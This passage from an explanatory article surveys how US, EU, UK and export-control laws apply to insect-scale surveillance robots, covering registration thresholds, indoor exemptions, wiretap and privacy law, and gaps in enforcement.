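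A 1-gram robot flown outdoors for commercial surveillance would therefore need registration. It would also have to comply with Remote ID by broadcasting its identity and location by radio, and the transmitter would take up some of its tiny payload. However, the FAA says that Part 107 does not apply indoors.

Current European Union drone rules depend on cameras as well as weight. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Drones (UAS)*, operators of drones under 250 grams must register if the drone has a camera or another sensor that can collect personal data, unless it is a toy. Drones in the "open" category, which need no prior authorisation, must stay within sight of the pilot or an observer. Fully autonomous drones are not allowed in that category, so a robot that chose its own route would need an authorisation.

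*Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French site Helicomicro, describes a proposed rule change that EASA published on 18 September. It would lower the registration threshold for drones to 100 grams, but operators of lighter drones would no longer have to register because of a camera. This would exempt the operator of a 27-gram Crazyflie with a camera, or of a 70-gram Black Hornet in civilian hands.

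That is hard to reconcile with the reform's aim, which an EU official quoted by SpaceWar described in February as "making sure that every drone can be linked to a particular operator". DroneXL (2026) expects the first changes from mid-2028 and the full system no earlier than 2031, so lawmakers have time to restore the camera rule.

Manufacturers also design drones to stay under weight limits. According to DroneXL, the Chinese drone maker DJI sold a 199-gram version of one model in Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams. A European limit of 100 grams could encourage companies to build better camera drones just below it. Such drones may affect privacy sooner than robots weighing a gram.

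Britain has used the 100-gram threshold since January 2026. People flying drones under 100 grams need neither a theory test nor registration, even if the drone has a camera, though the Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* says they must still follow the applicable flying rules. The CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the change could affect up to 500,000 people.

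The weight thresholds in EU drone rules make no difference indoors, where insect-scale robots would be most useful for spying. EASA's draft guide, *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, says the rules do not cover indoor flights. Crawling robots and cockroaches are not aircraft, so drone rules do not cover them anywhere.

### Eavesdropping, privacy and export law

Other laws apply whatever the device. The US federal Wiretap Act generally makes it a crime to record a private conversation secretly unless at least one participant consents, and some states require everyone's consent. The Act also restricts making, selling and possessing devices designed mainly for secret listening, so a robot built for that purpose could be illegal even before anyone flies it.

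Silent video is less well covered. The Wiretap Act protects communications, so a robot that takes pictures without sound falls mainly under state laws on voyeurism, trespass and privacy, which vary. The Constitution's limits on searches also apply when police use robots. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court required a warrant for scanning a home with a thermal camera, a technology the public did not generally use. The same reasoning would probably apply to a robot inside the home.

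EU data-protection law covers images and recordings of identifiable people, except those made for purely personal or household activities. Secretly recording someone else's home or office would be hard to fit within that exception. Germany also bans certain transmitting devices that are disguised as other objects and intended for secret listening or filming. In 2017 its regulator used an earlier version of this ban against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. The current ban might also cover a robot disguised as an insect.

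Enforcement is the harder problem, because a victim has to notice the robot and the police then have to find out who sent it. Registration does little to help because, as DroneXL argues, hostile operators won't register. Robots under 100 grams may soon not need to be registered at all.

Export controls leave gaps too. More than 40 countries coordinate controls on sensitive technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its entry for civilian drones covers aircraft that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour. An insect-scale robot that flies for four minutes is far below either limit, though military versions and some components may fall under other entries.

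The United States separately controls exports of devices designed mainly to intercept communications secretly, a category that could include a listening robot. EU controls on "cyber-surveillance" focus on equipment that takes data from information and telecommunications systems, so a robot that simply records a room may fall outside them. Export rules generally exempt published research. The papers from MIT and NUDT are already public, and controls on finished robots would not restrict access to the knowledge in them.
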